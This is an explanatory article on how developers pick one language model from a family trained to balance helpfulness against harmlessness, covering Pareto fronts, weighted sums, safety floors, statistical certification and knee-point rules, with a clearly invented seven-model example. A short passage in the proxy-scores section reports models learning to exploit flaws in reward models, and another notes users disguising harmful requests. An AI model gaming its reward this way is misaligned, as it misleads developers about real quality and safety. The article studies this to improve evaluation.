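# Choosing one model from a set trained to balance alignment objectives differently

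## What is being chosen, and from what

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Their developers then adjust how they behave, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, the developer trains a scoring program (a reward model) to match their judgements, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well. With only one score, the developer can keep the model that scores highest. But most developers care about several. For example, they want a model that answers questions fully but refuses to help with a poisoning, and improving one score often lowers the other. Training can then produce a range of models that balance the scores differently, and someone has to choose which one to use.

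An *objective* is a measured quality that someone wants more of, such as a helpfulness score or the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely. A *family of trade-off models* is a set of models, or of settings of a single adjustable model, that balance the same objectives differently. The *chooser* is the person or body that picks one member of the family for use, and that member is the *operating point*. Researchers call the chooser the "decision maker".

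The choice is easy to overlook in ordinary practice. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard RLHF commits the model to a single average preference chosen by the developer, so users who want a different balance cannot get it. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object that engineers who settle the trade-off before training become responsible for a decision that others can hardly inspect.

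### Why the objectives conflict

The simplest source of conflict is refusal, because a model that declines every doubtful request is very safe but not very useful. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained an adjustable model and asked it which animals people can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk and bear. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave a similar list and added a reminder about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologised and declined to answer.

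The same conflict arises in training, where a change to the model's parameters that raises its helpfulness score may lower its harmlessness score. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on one objective at a time. Reward models gave one of the two resulting models 1.91 on helpfulness and −1.23 on harmlessness, and gave the other −0.35 and 1.12. When a separate language model graded the answers, the two models were almost level on harmlessness (8.47 and 8.71) but still far apart on helpfulness (5.79 and 3.57). How much safety a developer must give up for helpfulness therefore depends partly on who or what grades the answers.

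Not every pair of objectives conflicts. Lee and colleagues also trained models to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the original post, and found that the two reward models scored answers almost independently, so there was little trade-off. When objectives do conflict, there may be no obvious common scale for weighing them. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes helpfulness and harmlessness as having "no natural scalarization", meaning no natural way to combine them into one number.

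### Three ways to make the family

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each balance. The developer picks a set of weights, adds up the reward scores in those proportions, trains a model on the total, and starts again with other weights. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs to cover eleven balances of harmlessness and helpfulness, which took 101.94 hours on an A100, a data-centre processor. Trying fewer, more widely spaced weights would take less time, but Rame and colleagues note that a small change in the weights can change the resulting model a great deal, so the developer could miss the model somebody would have wanted.

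Merging cuts the number of training runs to one per objective. In rewarded soups (Rame and colleagues, 2023), a developer trains one model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then averages their parameters. With two models θ₁ and θ₂, the merged model is λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, and varying λ from 0 to 1 produces a family of models with no further training. This seems to work because models that start from the same pretrained parameters stay close enough together for the points between them to be good models too. On two summarisation tasks, the merged family came close to matching the family from separate runs. *Bone Soups* (2025) trains the models on combinations of rewards before merging them. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) searches over the merge settings, using a statistical model of past results to pick the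 next merge to test. This search beat random search in 11 of 12 comparisons, though it gained little where λ was the only setting.

Merging proportions are easy to confuse with preferences, but a chooser who cares equally about two objectives may not want λ = 0.5. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found that using a user's stated preference weights directly as merging proportions left up to 24.7 percent of the attainable value unused on a summarisation task. Their method instead runs an evolutionary search to build a set of good merges, then uses the user's weights to select one.

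The third method trains one model that takes the weights as an input. He and colleagues put the weights before the user's question as special markers, and Lee and colleagues write them out in words ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"). Lee and colleagues' training focuses on the weights the model currently handles worst. It took 8.95 hours, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for separate runs. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, don't change the prompt. They add an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each objective. The weights set the proportions in which the adapters are mixed and, during training, how much each reward counts. Their method, LambdaMix, needs one run and 32,000 sampled answers, while merging needs two runs and 64,000, and five separately trained models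 need 160,000.

The two teams differ on whether writing the weights into the prompt is enough. Karouzos and Aletras found that a prompt-based method barely responded to the weights. On one model, its helpfulness score moved by 0.30 across the whole range of weights, compared with 1.93 for LambdaMix. Lee and colleagues got wide ranges from prompts alone, but with a different training procedure, which Karouzos and Aletras did not test. Either way, a developer can now get a whole family of models from one training run, so cost is a much weaker reason than it was in 2023 for settling the balance in advance.

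### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some members of a family can be thrown out without asking anybody about their values. Write fᵢ(x) for the score of model x on objective i, with higher scores better. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give the standard definition: x *dominates* y if

fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every objective i, and fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(y) for at least one objective j.

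One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* consists of the models in the set that no other model in the set dominates. If one model on the front is better than another on one objective, it is worse on at least one other.

Seven invented models will serve as an example. The data are made up, and the models stand for no real system.

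| Model | Helpfulness score | Harmful requests handled safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 79 | 74 |
| C | 76 | 84 |
| D | 70 | 87 |
| E | 62 | 94 |
| F | 52 | 97 |
| G | 40 | 98 |

Helpfulness falls and safety rises at each step down the table, so no model dominates another and all seven are on the front. An eighth model at (75, 83) would not be on the front, because C scores higher on both.

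In practice, a family can include models that are dominated by others in it. Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix at eleven weight settings on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, and one of the eleven was dominated by another. The prompt-based rival produced only five models that were not dominated. A model can also be dominated by one trained with a different method. At even weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 on helpfulness and 8.487 on harmlessness, while the better of two separately trained models at the same weights scored 5.040 and 7.747. Someone who saw only the separately trained models might deliberate over how much safety to trade for helpfulness, even though another training method offered more of both. A front is always relative to a particular set of models, and Rame and colleagues concede that the true front is unknown for real applications.

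Discarding the dominated models also carries a risk. Miettinen warns in *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization* that ignoring everything off the front is acceptable only if no objective is missing or merely approximated, and reward models are approximations by design. The eighth model, at (75, 83), scores one point lower than C on each measure. If it were much better at something the two scores don't measure, such as admitting uncertainty, discarding it would be a mistake.

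### Weights and exchange rates

Dominance leaves all seven models standing, so a chooser needs something more. The commonest device is the *weighted sum*. Each objective gets a weight wᵢ, the weights are zero or more and add up to one, and the winner is the model with the largest total:

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x).

For two objectives a single number will do. Let H be helpfulness, S safety and w the weight on helpfulness. The total is wH + (1 − w)S. Dividing by (1 − w) does not change which model comes first, and it gives

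S + kH, where k = w / (1 − w).

The *exchange rate* k is the most points of safety the chooser would give up for one more point of helpfulness. It is often easier to think about than a weight. At k = 0.5, the chooser would accept a drop of up to half a percentage point in the share of requests handled safely for each extra point of helpfulness.

Comparing neighbouring models shows which is best at a given rate k. Going from C to B gains 3 points of helpfulness and loses 10 of safety, so B is better only if k exceeds 10/3, or about 3.33. Going from B to A gains 1 point of helpfulness and loses 14 of safety, so A is better only if k exceeds 14. Going from E to C gains 14 points of helpfulness and loses 10 of safety, so C is better once k exceeds about 0.71. The same arithmetic for the other pairs gives the best model for every value of k.

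| Exchange rate k | Weight on helpfulness w | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| above 14 | above 0.93 | A |
| 3.33 to 14 | 0.77 to 0.93 | B |
| 0.71 to 3.33 | 0.42 to 0.77 | C |
| 0.30 to 0.71 | 0.23 to 0.42 | E |
| 0.083 to 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.23 | F |
| below 0.083 | below 0.08 | G |

The intervals differ a good deal in width, and C alone covers about a third of all possible weights. C is the best choice for any exchange rate between 1 and 3, so a chooser who knows their rate is in that range doesn't need to work it out more exactly.

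One weakness of weights, which the table doesn't show, is that their meaning depends on the units of the scores. At even weights, k is 1 and C wins. Suppose the developer reports helpfulness out of 10 rather than 100, so C's score changes from 76 to 7.6. Even weights then trade one point of safety for one new point of helpfulness, which equals ten old ones. On the old scale, k has dropped to 0.1 and F wins, though nobody's values have changed. We therefore can't determine what a person cares about from "equal weights" without knowing how the developer scaled the scores.

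LambdaMix rescales each reward by its spread among a handful of answers to the same question before applying the training weights. Karouzos and Aletras note that training then need not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the raw scores, so a weight of 0.5 only identifies a training setting. Changing the weight usually moves the average scores in the expected direction, with one small reversal in helpfulness on Qwen3.5-9B. Scores on a single question may not follow this pattern. For a prompt about manipulative marketing, harmlessness fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8 as the weight moved steadily towards helpfulness. The measured scores at each setting are therefore a better basis for choosing a model than the weight itself.

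### The model that no weight selects

D does not appear in the second table, although no model dominates it. D beats C only if k is below 0.5, because it scores 6 points lower on helpfulness and 3 points higher on safety. It beats E only if k is above 0.875, because it scores 7 points lower on safety and 8 points higher on helpfulness. No value of k meets both conditions, so D is an *unsupported point*, a model on the Pareto front that no set of weights in a weighted sum would select.

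The reason is visible on a plot of the models with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other. A straight line from C to E passes through a safety of 88.3 at D's helpfulness of 70. D's safety is 87, just below the line, so the front has a dent there. Miettinen gives the general result that weighted sums can find every point on the front when the problem is convex, because the front then has no dents, but may miss some points otherwise.

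Weighted sums can exclude a model like D during training and again during selection. Separate training runs on weighted sums yield supported points when the training fully succeeds, as Lee and colleagues explain, so a developer may never produce a model like D. If one does arise, from a merge or an imperfect run, a chooser who ranks the family by a weighted sum will pass over it.

D can be a sensible choice. Someone who requires at least 85 percent safety and then wants as much helpfulness as possible will pick it, as will someone who minimises the worst shortfall. Kong and colleagues use a rule of the second kind, the Tchebyshev utility, which measures how far a model falls short of the best attainable score on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and counts only the larger result. The best scores in the example are 80 for helpfulness and 98 for safety. C falls short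 by 4 and 14, D by 10 and 11, and E by 18 and 4, so D wins at even weights.

The best argument against D is that a mixture can beat it. If the developer sends a random four sevenths of conversations to C and the rest to E, average helpfulness is 70, the same as D's, and average safety is higher, at 88.3. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) caution in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* that a Pareto set can be wrong if the analysis ignores random mixtures that are allowed. Qiu and colleagues show in theory that weighted sums can reach every Pareto optimal policy if policies may act at random, but not if they must be deterministic. Even with random policies, the weights give poor control. At k = 0.71, C, E and every mixture of the two tie, so no weight singles out the mixture that replaces D.

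Whether a mixture is acceptable is a practical question. Two people who send the same request may get different treatment, and someone with bad intentions can keep opening new conversations until they get C. A developer who finds these effects unacceptable has good reason to keep D on the list.

### Four roles for the chooser

To describe when the chooser takes part, Miettinen's lectures use a classification of four possible roles that Hwang and Masud published in 1979.

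The choice can also be left to a formula that finds a neutral compromise, such as the model closest to the best attainable scores, or a knee point, where a small gain on either objective requires a large loss on the other. People then don't have to agree on a model, but somebody still has to pick the formula, and Miettinen notes that how one measures "closest" greatly affects the answer.

A chooser can also state preferences before the optimisation starts. If the chooser declares an exchange rate of 1, the developer trains for that rate and, if all goes well, gets C without having to train the other six models. Ordinary RLHF comes closest to this approach, with the developer as chooser.

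When the choice comes after training instead of before, the developer produces the whole family of models and shows it to the chooser with each model's scores, and the chooser picks one. Miettinen says the advantage is that the chooser can see what is possible. The disadvantages she gives are the computation needed to produce the family and the difficulty of displaying it when there are more than two objectives.

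In the fourth role, the chooser takes part in the search. The chooser sees C, asks for more safety, sees E, finds it too unhelpful, asks for something in between, and stops at D. This requires producing only the models that interest the chooser and lets the chooser change their mind along the way, but it takes the chooser's time and attention. In any of the last three roles, the chooser may express a preference without naming a number, for example by comparing answers so that an analyst can infer the weights from the comparisons.

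With an adjustable model, the choice can be made again in every conversation, and the user can make it instead of the developer. The developer still has to set the default and the permitted range of settings. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users who can lower the weight on harmlessness may get more harmful answers, and they recommend testing the settings before deployment and restricting them where needed.

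The usual argument for choosing after the models are trained is that people find it hard to say what they want before they know what they can have. Osika and colleagues argue that the more complex the problem, the less likely choosers are to be able to state their preferences beforehand, even approximately. Miettinen adds that hopes formed in advance tend to be either too high or too low. A chooser who demands a helpfulness of 80 and 98 percent safety is asking for a model that is not in the family. One who asks for only 85 percent safety may never learn that they could have had 94 percent by giving up 8 more points of helpfulness.

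That argument is a strong one against fixing a number before people see the range of models, but it proves less about what happens afterwards. Osika and colleagues base it partly on research suggesting that people often work out their preferences as they choose, and that the context affects the result. If so, the models the developer shows, and how it shows them, may help form the preference that the choice is supposed to express. The size of the set is also a problem, because with five objectives it can contain hundreds of models, and the developer usually wants only one.

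## Setting minimum standards and testing them on noisy measurements

A simple way to get from many models to one is to rule out every model that fails a minimum standard and take the best of the rest. Optimisation researchers call this the ε-constraint method. The chooser sets a floor for one objective and then maximises the other:

choose the model x with the largest H(x), among those with S(x) ≥ floor,

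where H is helpfulness and S is safety, as before. With more than two objectives, all but one get a floor.

In the seven-model example, a floor of 85 percent on safety rules out A, B and C. D is the most helpful of the remaining four, so it becomes the operating point, although no set of weights could have selected it. A floor of 90 percent also rules out D and leaves E as the best choice.

| Floor on safety (%) | Model chosen | Helpfulness |
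|---|---|---|
| 60 or less | A | 80 |
| above 60, up to 74 | B | 79 |
| above 74, up to 84 | C | 76 |
| above 84, up to 87 | D | 70 |
| above 87, up to 94 | E | 62 |
| above 94, up to 97 | F | 52 |
| above 97, up to 98 | G | 40 |

Developers can also set minimum standards during training. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) compares training methods on synthetic data for which the true Pareto front is known. Training on one objective alone missed large parts of the front, as did training on data biased towards one fixed weighting. Maximising one reward while requiring a minimum level of the other came close to the true front.

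Some training resembles a floor but still lets extra helpfulness make up for a lower safety score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 as maximising helpfulness within the limits of a safety policy. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets zero however helpful it is, much as it would under a floor. But a borderline answer scoring 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety gets a higher reward than one scoring 0.7 and 1.0. In the example, choosing the model with the highest product of the two scores would pick C, which a floor of 85 rules out.

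### Sampling error

A developer estimates each model's safety rate from a limited number of test prompts, although the example so far has treated the rate as exact. Suppose D handled 174 of 200 harmful prompts safely, or 87 percent. Another 200 prompts would probably give a slightly different figure, so the developer needs to know how low the true rate could plausibly be.

The usual shortcut is a normal approximation. It treats the measured rate p, from n independent prompts, as normally distributed around the true rate with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is then

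p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For D, this gives a lower bound of 0.87 − 1.645 × 0.0238, or about 83 percent. The developer can't certify that D is above 85 percent, so it chooses E, whose lower bound is about 91 percent. Users lose 8 points of helpfulness because the test was small. If D scores 87 percent on 1,000 prompts instead, the standard error shrinks to 0.0106, the lower bound rises to about 85.3 percent, and D passes. At that score, D needs about 770 prompts to pass.

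Even with 1,000 prompts, passing depends a lot on chance. D needs at least 868 safe answers to pass, and a model whose true rate is exactly 87 percent will reach that number only about six times in ten.

The approximation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts. Counting answers like these as 36,000 separate observations would make the error look too small, since a model that fails a prompt once is more likely to fail it again. The approximation is also poor near 100 percent. A model with no failures in 200 prompts would get a standard error of zero, even though its true failure rate could be above zero. Strict floors need an exact binomial calculation and a lot of data. It takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand prompts.

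### The best of many measurements

A developer who measures many models and keeps the top scorer will usually overestimate how good it is. Suppose twenty models all have a true safety rate of 84 percent, and the developer tests each on its own 200 prompts. On average, the top scorer will measure about 89 percent because it was lucky with its prompts, even though none of the twenty meets a floor of 85 percent.

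Choosing the most helpful model that passes a floor has the same problem. More helpful models tend to be less safe, so the rule favours models close to the floor, including some that are truly below it and passed because of noise. The risk grows with the number of candidates. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives the example of 50 independent tests, each with a 1 percent chance of a false pass, where the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent.

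The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on fresh prompts. With the twenty models, the winner's score would probably fall back to about 84. But if the winner fails, the developer has to retest other models, and each retest is another chance of a false pass, so it is better to plan for all the tests at the start.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a general procedure for choosing among settings of a system that has already been trained. The user picks a limit α on the average rate of some failure, and a tolerance δ for the chance of choosing a setting that breaks the limit. If R is the true failure rate and λ the chosen setting, the guarantee is

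P(R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

A safety floor of 85 percent corresponds to an α of 0.15. Applied to a family of models, the procedure runs as follows.

1. For each model, start from the assumption that it breaks the limit. This is the null hypothesis.
2. Calculate a p-value, a bound on the chance of results at least this good if the assumption were true. For D, with 130 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, it is about 0.04.
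3. Certify models with a method that keeps the chance of even one false pass, across all the tests, below δ.
4. Choose any certified model, for whatever reason. The developer can use the same data again here, because the guarantee covers every certified model at once.

If no model passes, the developer gets no answer and has to collect more data, train another model or accept a lower floor.

The best-known method for the third step is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. With seven models and a δ of 0.05, each model needs a p-value of about 0.007 or less. D's p-value of 0.04 is too high, so E is again the choice, even with 1,000 prompts.

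Fixed-sequence testing lets D pass. The developer sets the order of the tests before seeing the test data, tests each model at the full δ of 0.05, and stops at the first failure. Testing starts with the safest model. G, F and E pass easily, and D passes with a p-value of 0.04. C fails because its measured rate is below the floor, so testing stops. D is the most helpful of the four certified models.

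This needs no correction for multiple tests because a false pass can only happen if the first truly unacceptable model in the sequence passes. The developer tests that model only once, with at most a 5 percent chance that it passes, and if it fails, the models after it are never tested. A bad order doesn't break the guarantee, but it can make the procedure useless. If the developer started with A, testing would stop immediately with nothing certified.

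Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on image recognition and medical cost data, not on chatbots. One experiment imposed two limits and allowed the procedure to break them up to 10 percent of the time. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, one version broke them 10 percent of the time, so it met the guarantee in that experiment without being overly cautious.

### Pareto Testing

The right order for testing is obvious with seven models and one floor, but not with thousands of settings and several floors, perhaps one on safety and another on factual accuracy. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses part of the data to find an order.

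The method splits the test data in two. The first part is used to measure every objective and keep only the settings on the Pareto front. The method then calculates a p-value for each minimum standard and gives each setting its largest one, because a setting has to meet all the standards. It sorts the settings from the smallest p-value to the largest, so those most likely to pass come first. It then tests them in that order on the second part of the data and stops at the first failure. From the settings that pass, it picks the one that does best on the objective without a minimum standard. The guarantee holds because the second part of the data wasn't used to choose the order.

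The Pareto Testing experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018, on five text classification tasks. The goal was to choose, from 6,480 combinations of three ways to save computation, the one that used the least computation without losing too much accuracy. Choosing the combination that used the least computation among those whose measured accuracy loss was within the limit didn't work, because the true loss exceeded the limit more often than the 10 percent allowed. Pareto Testing stayed within that 10 percent, and on all five tasks it found settings that used less computation than those found by the other methods that did so.

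Testing a model against one minimum standard doesn't ensure that it meets another. Farzaneh and Simeone show this with a wireless network that had limits on the delay for two classes of user. When they tested only the first limit, the chosen setting violated the second in 83 percent of runs, and when they tested only the second, it violated the first in 87 percent. Pareto Testing controlled both.

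However, splitting the data leaves fewer prompts for the tests. If the developer in the example used 500 of the 1,000 prompts to find the front and the order, D's lower bound from the other 500 would be about 84.5, and D would fail. For a small family with a known order, it is better to skip the first stage and use all the prompts for the tests.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also prove that any random mixture of certified settings keeps the guarantee. This covers mixtures of D and E but not mixtures of C and E, since C failed. A developer could still test a mixture of C and E as a separate candidate. Sending nine tenths of conversations to C and the rest to E would give an average safety of exactly 85 percent and a helpfulness of 74.6, compared with D's 70. The developer would need to send somewhat more conversations to E to have a realistic chance of passing the test.

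### Successors for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a test of this kind into the training of chatbots. They start from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The method then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, but it does not check how likely the finished model is to exceed that limit.

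HC-RLHF sets aside some prompts for a final test. During training, it applies the harm limit to a deliberately pessimistic estimate, the average harm plus a multiple of the standard deviation, to leave some margin. The developer then uses Student's t-distribution to calculate an upper bound on average harm from the prompts set aside. The procedure returns the model if this bound is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise. If a model fails, a developer with a family of models may already have a safer one available.

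Chittepu and colleagues set the tolerance at 10 percent and ran the procedure 30 times on a small model, and it never returned an unsafe one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because 30 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 9.5 percent. They also ran Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF once at each of five limits. Safe RLHF broke the two strictest limits, while HC-RLHF met all five. The extra caution did not seem to make the answers less useful. GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful on 55 of 100 test prompts and the Safe RLHF answer more helpful on 30, with 15 ties.

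Farzaneh and Simeone cover several other extensions. One replaces the single order with a graph of what the developer already expects, for example that longer and more detailed prompt templates are usually more reliable, and they apply it to choosing prompts for a language model. Another extension, adaptive Learn then Test, lets a developer check results repeatedly while adding prompts. A developer who sees D fail on 200 prompts will often want to add more and check again until it passes, but with an ordinary bound, every check is another chance of a false pass. The adaptive method uses a different measure of evidence that stays valid whenever the developer stops, and it tests promising candidates on more of the prompts.

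### When the scores are proxies

More test prompts reduce sampling error, but they can't correct a grader's systematic mistakes. Suppose the program that grades D's answers misses one unsafe answer in five and never flags a safe one. It reports 13 percent of answers as unsafe when the true figure is 16.25 percent. D's measured safety rate is then 87 percent, but its real rate is just under 84 percent. A test with 10,000 prompts would wrongly certify, with high confidence, that D's safety rate is above 85 percent.

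HC-RLHF has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers the harm score from a learned cost model, not how often people would find the answers harmful.

Training makes this worse, since it rewards a model for high scores even when the grader gives them by mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. As training against a second, imperfect reward model moved a language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. This probably matters most at the ends of a front, where training has pushed hardest on a single score. *MATO* (2026) reports that methods that trained models for each balance of helpfulness and humour gave smooth, well-spread fronts, but were also more prone to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without giving meaningful answers. A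 front can therefore look good partly because of flaws in the graders.

Tan and colleagues provide the best direct comparison here. The harmlessness gap between two single-objective models almost vanished when the grader changed from the reward models used in training to a large language model judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. They also scored four models meant to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, including one trained with their own method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC).

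| Model (8 billion parameters) | Reward models: helpful, harmless | Language-model judge: helpful, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Single objective, more cautious | −0.35, 1.12 | 3.57, 8.71 |
| Single objective, more helpful | 1.91, −1.23 | 5.79, 8.47 |
| PLC | 1.93, 0.18 | 5.71, 9.28 |

The front consists of the cautious model and PLC under the reward models' scores, and of the helpful model and PLC under the judge's. The helpful model's place on the front is weak evidence of a real advantage, since it leads PLC by only 0.08 points and scores for individual answers vary by about 2. The cautious model's drop from the front is more serious, because the reward models rate it by far the most harmless of the six, while the judge scores it below PLC on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who set a minimum of 0.5 on the harmlessness reward would deploy the cautious model, which is less safe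 and much less helpful than PLC by the judge's scores.

That comparison is between two kinds of automatic grader, and the judge may be wrong too. *SHARD* (2026) checks a different judge, Gemma 4 31B, against people. Three annotators compared pairs of answers in 50 samples, and the judge agreed with their majority about which answer was more helpful 76 percent of the time. With so few samples, the true rate could easily be anywhere from the mid-60s to the high 80s. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the judge's disagreement with the majority probably comes from pairs where neither answer was clearly more helpful.

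The results of human evaluation also depend on who the raters are. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses raters who didn't know which model had written each answer, which is good practice. But they were student volunteers with experience in machine learning or language research, not a representative sample of chatbot users.

Developers can reduce proxy error by grading the finished models with reward models that weren't used in training, as Lee and colleagues do in one of their checks. This catches tricks that work on only one grader, but not mistakes that the graders share. A better approach is to have people label some of the answers and use those labels to correct the automatic grades. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a method, R-AutoEval+, that does this and adjusts how much it relies on the automatic judge as it gathers evidence of the judge's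 accuracy. In the example, human labels on a few hundred of D's answers could reveal the missed fifth, which 10,000 automatic grades would not.

The test prompts are also a proxy for what users will ask. Chittepu and colleagues point out that their guarantee assumes the mix of prompts stays the same after release, and that people may rephrase requests to evade detection. One useful way to handle this uncertainty, described by Osika and colleagues, is to work out the conditions under which an option would miss its threshold. Suppose D handles 95 percent of plainly worded harmful requests safely but only 55 percent of disguised ones, and a fifth of the test prompts are disguised. Its average is 87 percent. If disguised requests rise above a quarter of the total, its average falls below the 85 percent threshold. The developer can't know next year's share but can judge whether a quarter is plausible,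 and for a popular chatbot it may well be.

### Is the floor an arbitrary number?

These statistical tests check whether a model meets a minimum that someone had to choose. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave both the limit and the tolerance to the user, and testing cannot show that 85 is a better minimum than 80 or 90.

Critics of floors can also say that a floor makes the trade-off between objectives harder to see without avoiding it. With a floor of 85, the chooser gives up 6 points of helpfulness to gain 3 points of safety by moving from C to D. But safety above the floor doesn't affect the choice, so the same chooser would take D, at (70, 87), over a hypothetical model at (69, 99), refusing to give up one point of helpfulness for 12 points of safety. It is hard to imagine anyone who values safety this way.

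One objection to using an exchange rate is that some harms shouldn't be traded at all. Chittepu and colleagues argue that treating safety as a trade-off against helpfulness can lead to unacceptable responses in sensitive domains. In a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can make up for any failure. At an exchange rate above 14, model A scores highest even though it mishandles 40 percent of harmful requests. The extra helpfulness also doesn't compensate the person harmed, because the person who benefits from a fuller answer about poisons is not the one who gets poisoned.

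That argument seems right for the worst harms, but it doesn't support a floor of 85 percent on all harmful requests together. If requests for help with biological weapons made up 5 percent of the test prompts, a model could fail every one of them and still pass. The argument supports a separate and much stricter floor for each serious kind of harm. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues similarly limit the loss of accuracy in the worst class as well as on average. Strict floors take many prompts to test, as with the 3,000 without a failure mentioned earlier, which is a reason to reserve them for the harms that need them.

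For milder harms, the critics' argument is stronger, and a developer who still wants a floor should at least show how much it reduces helpfulness. In the example, raising the floor from 85 to 87 still selects D if the measured rates are correct, but raising it from 87 to 88 selects E instead, which is 8 points less helpful. People who disagree about the floor can then see whether their disagreement affects which model is chosen.

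## Rules that pick a model without asking anyone

A minimum standard works only if someone can choose the minimum and justify it. Other rules need only the models' scores. Many of them pick the model at a knee point, where a small gain on either objective would require a large loss on the other. Branke, Deb and colleagues argue in *Finding Knees in Multi-objective Optimization* (2004) that these are the most interesting points on the Pareto front.

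In the seven-model example, C looks like a knee because moving from C to B gains 3 points of helpfulness but loses 10 of safety, and moving from C to D gains 3 points of safety but loses 6 of helpfulness. An automatic rule needs a formula for identifying the knee, and researchers have proposed several. *Finding Knees in Bayesian Multi-Objective Optimization* (Heidari, Qing and colleagues, 2022) states that there is no unique definition. The main formulas all select C from the full set of seven models, but small changes to the set can make them give different answers.

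### Distance from the line between the extremes

The easiest formula to picture uses a straight line between the two models at the ends of the front. The knee is the model that sticks out furthest beyond the line. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025), an engineering paper, uses this version after putting both objectives on a scale from 0 to 1. For the seven models, the scaled scores are

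h = (H − 40) / 40 and s = (S − 60) / 38,

because helpfulness runs from 40 to 80 in the family and safety from 60 to 98. A is then at (1, 0) and G at (0, 1). The line between them is h + s = 1, and a model's distance beyond it is

d = (h + s − 1) / √2.

| Model | h | s | Distance, all seven models | Distance, A removed and axes rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0 | – |
| B | 0.975 | 0.368 | 0.243 | 0 |
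| C | 0.900 | 0.632 | 0.376 | 0.240 |
| D | 0.750 | 0.711 | 0.326 | 0.220 |
| E | 0.550 | 0.895 | 0.314 | 0.281 |
| F | 0.300 | 0.974 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| G | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

C is the knee of the full family. Suppose the developer never trained A, perhaps because 60 percent safety seemed too low. Helpfulness then runs from 40 to 79 and safety from 74 to 98, and the knee moves to E, although neither C nor E has changed. Users lose 14 points of helpfulness and gain 10 of safety because the developer left out a model that nobody was going to deploy.

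This happens because the rule has a built-in exchange rate, k. Maximising h + s is the same as maximising H/40 + S/38, or S + 0.95H, so k is 0.95, the family's safety range divided by its helpfulness range. C scores highest at any k between 0.71 and 3.33. Without A, the safety range is 24 and the helpfulness range is 39, so k drops to 0.62 and E scores highest.

Adding a useless model has the same effect as removing A. A model that refuses every request might score 0 on helpfulness and 100 on safety. The ranges would then be 40 and 80, k would be 0.5, and E would again be the knee.

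### When a knee is a weighted sum

*Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2026) states the result for any number of objectives. The distance knee is the winner of a weighted sum whose weights are the components of the direction perpendicular to the plane through the models that are best on each single objective. These weights are sensible only if they all have the same sign, which is always the case with two objectives. With three or more, the plane can tilt so that one weight is negative, and the rule would then favour worse scores on that objective.

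Chiu, Yen and Juan (2017), in *Minimum Manhattan Distance Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Making in Multiobjective Optimization*, reach a weighted sum differently. They express each gain or loss as a percentage of the objective's range in the family and prefer the option with the higher net percentage. A switch that loses 20 percent on one objective and gains 15 percent on each of two others is worth making, because the net gain is 10 percent. They prove that this rule picks the model with the smallest total shortfall from the best score on each objective. Their proof doesn't need smooth objective functions, though they say an earlier proof for the distance knee did. In the example, their rule and the distance rule always pick the same model.

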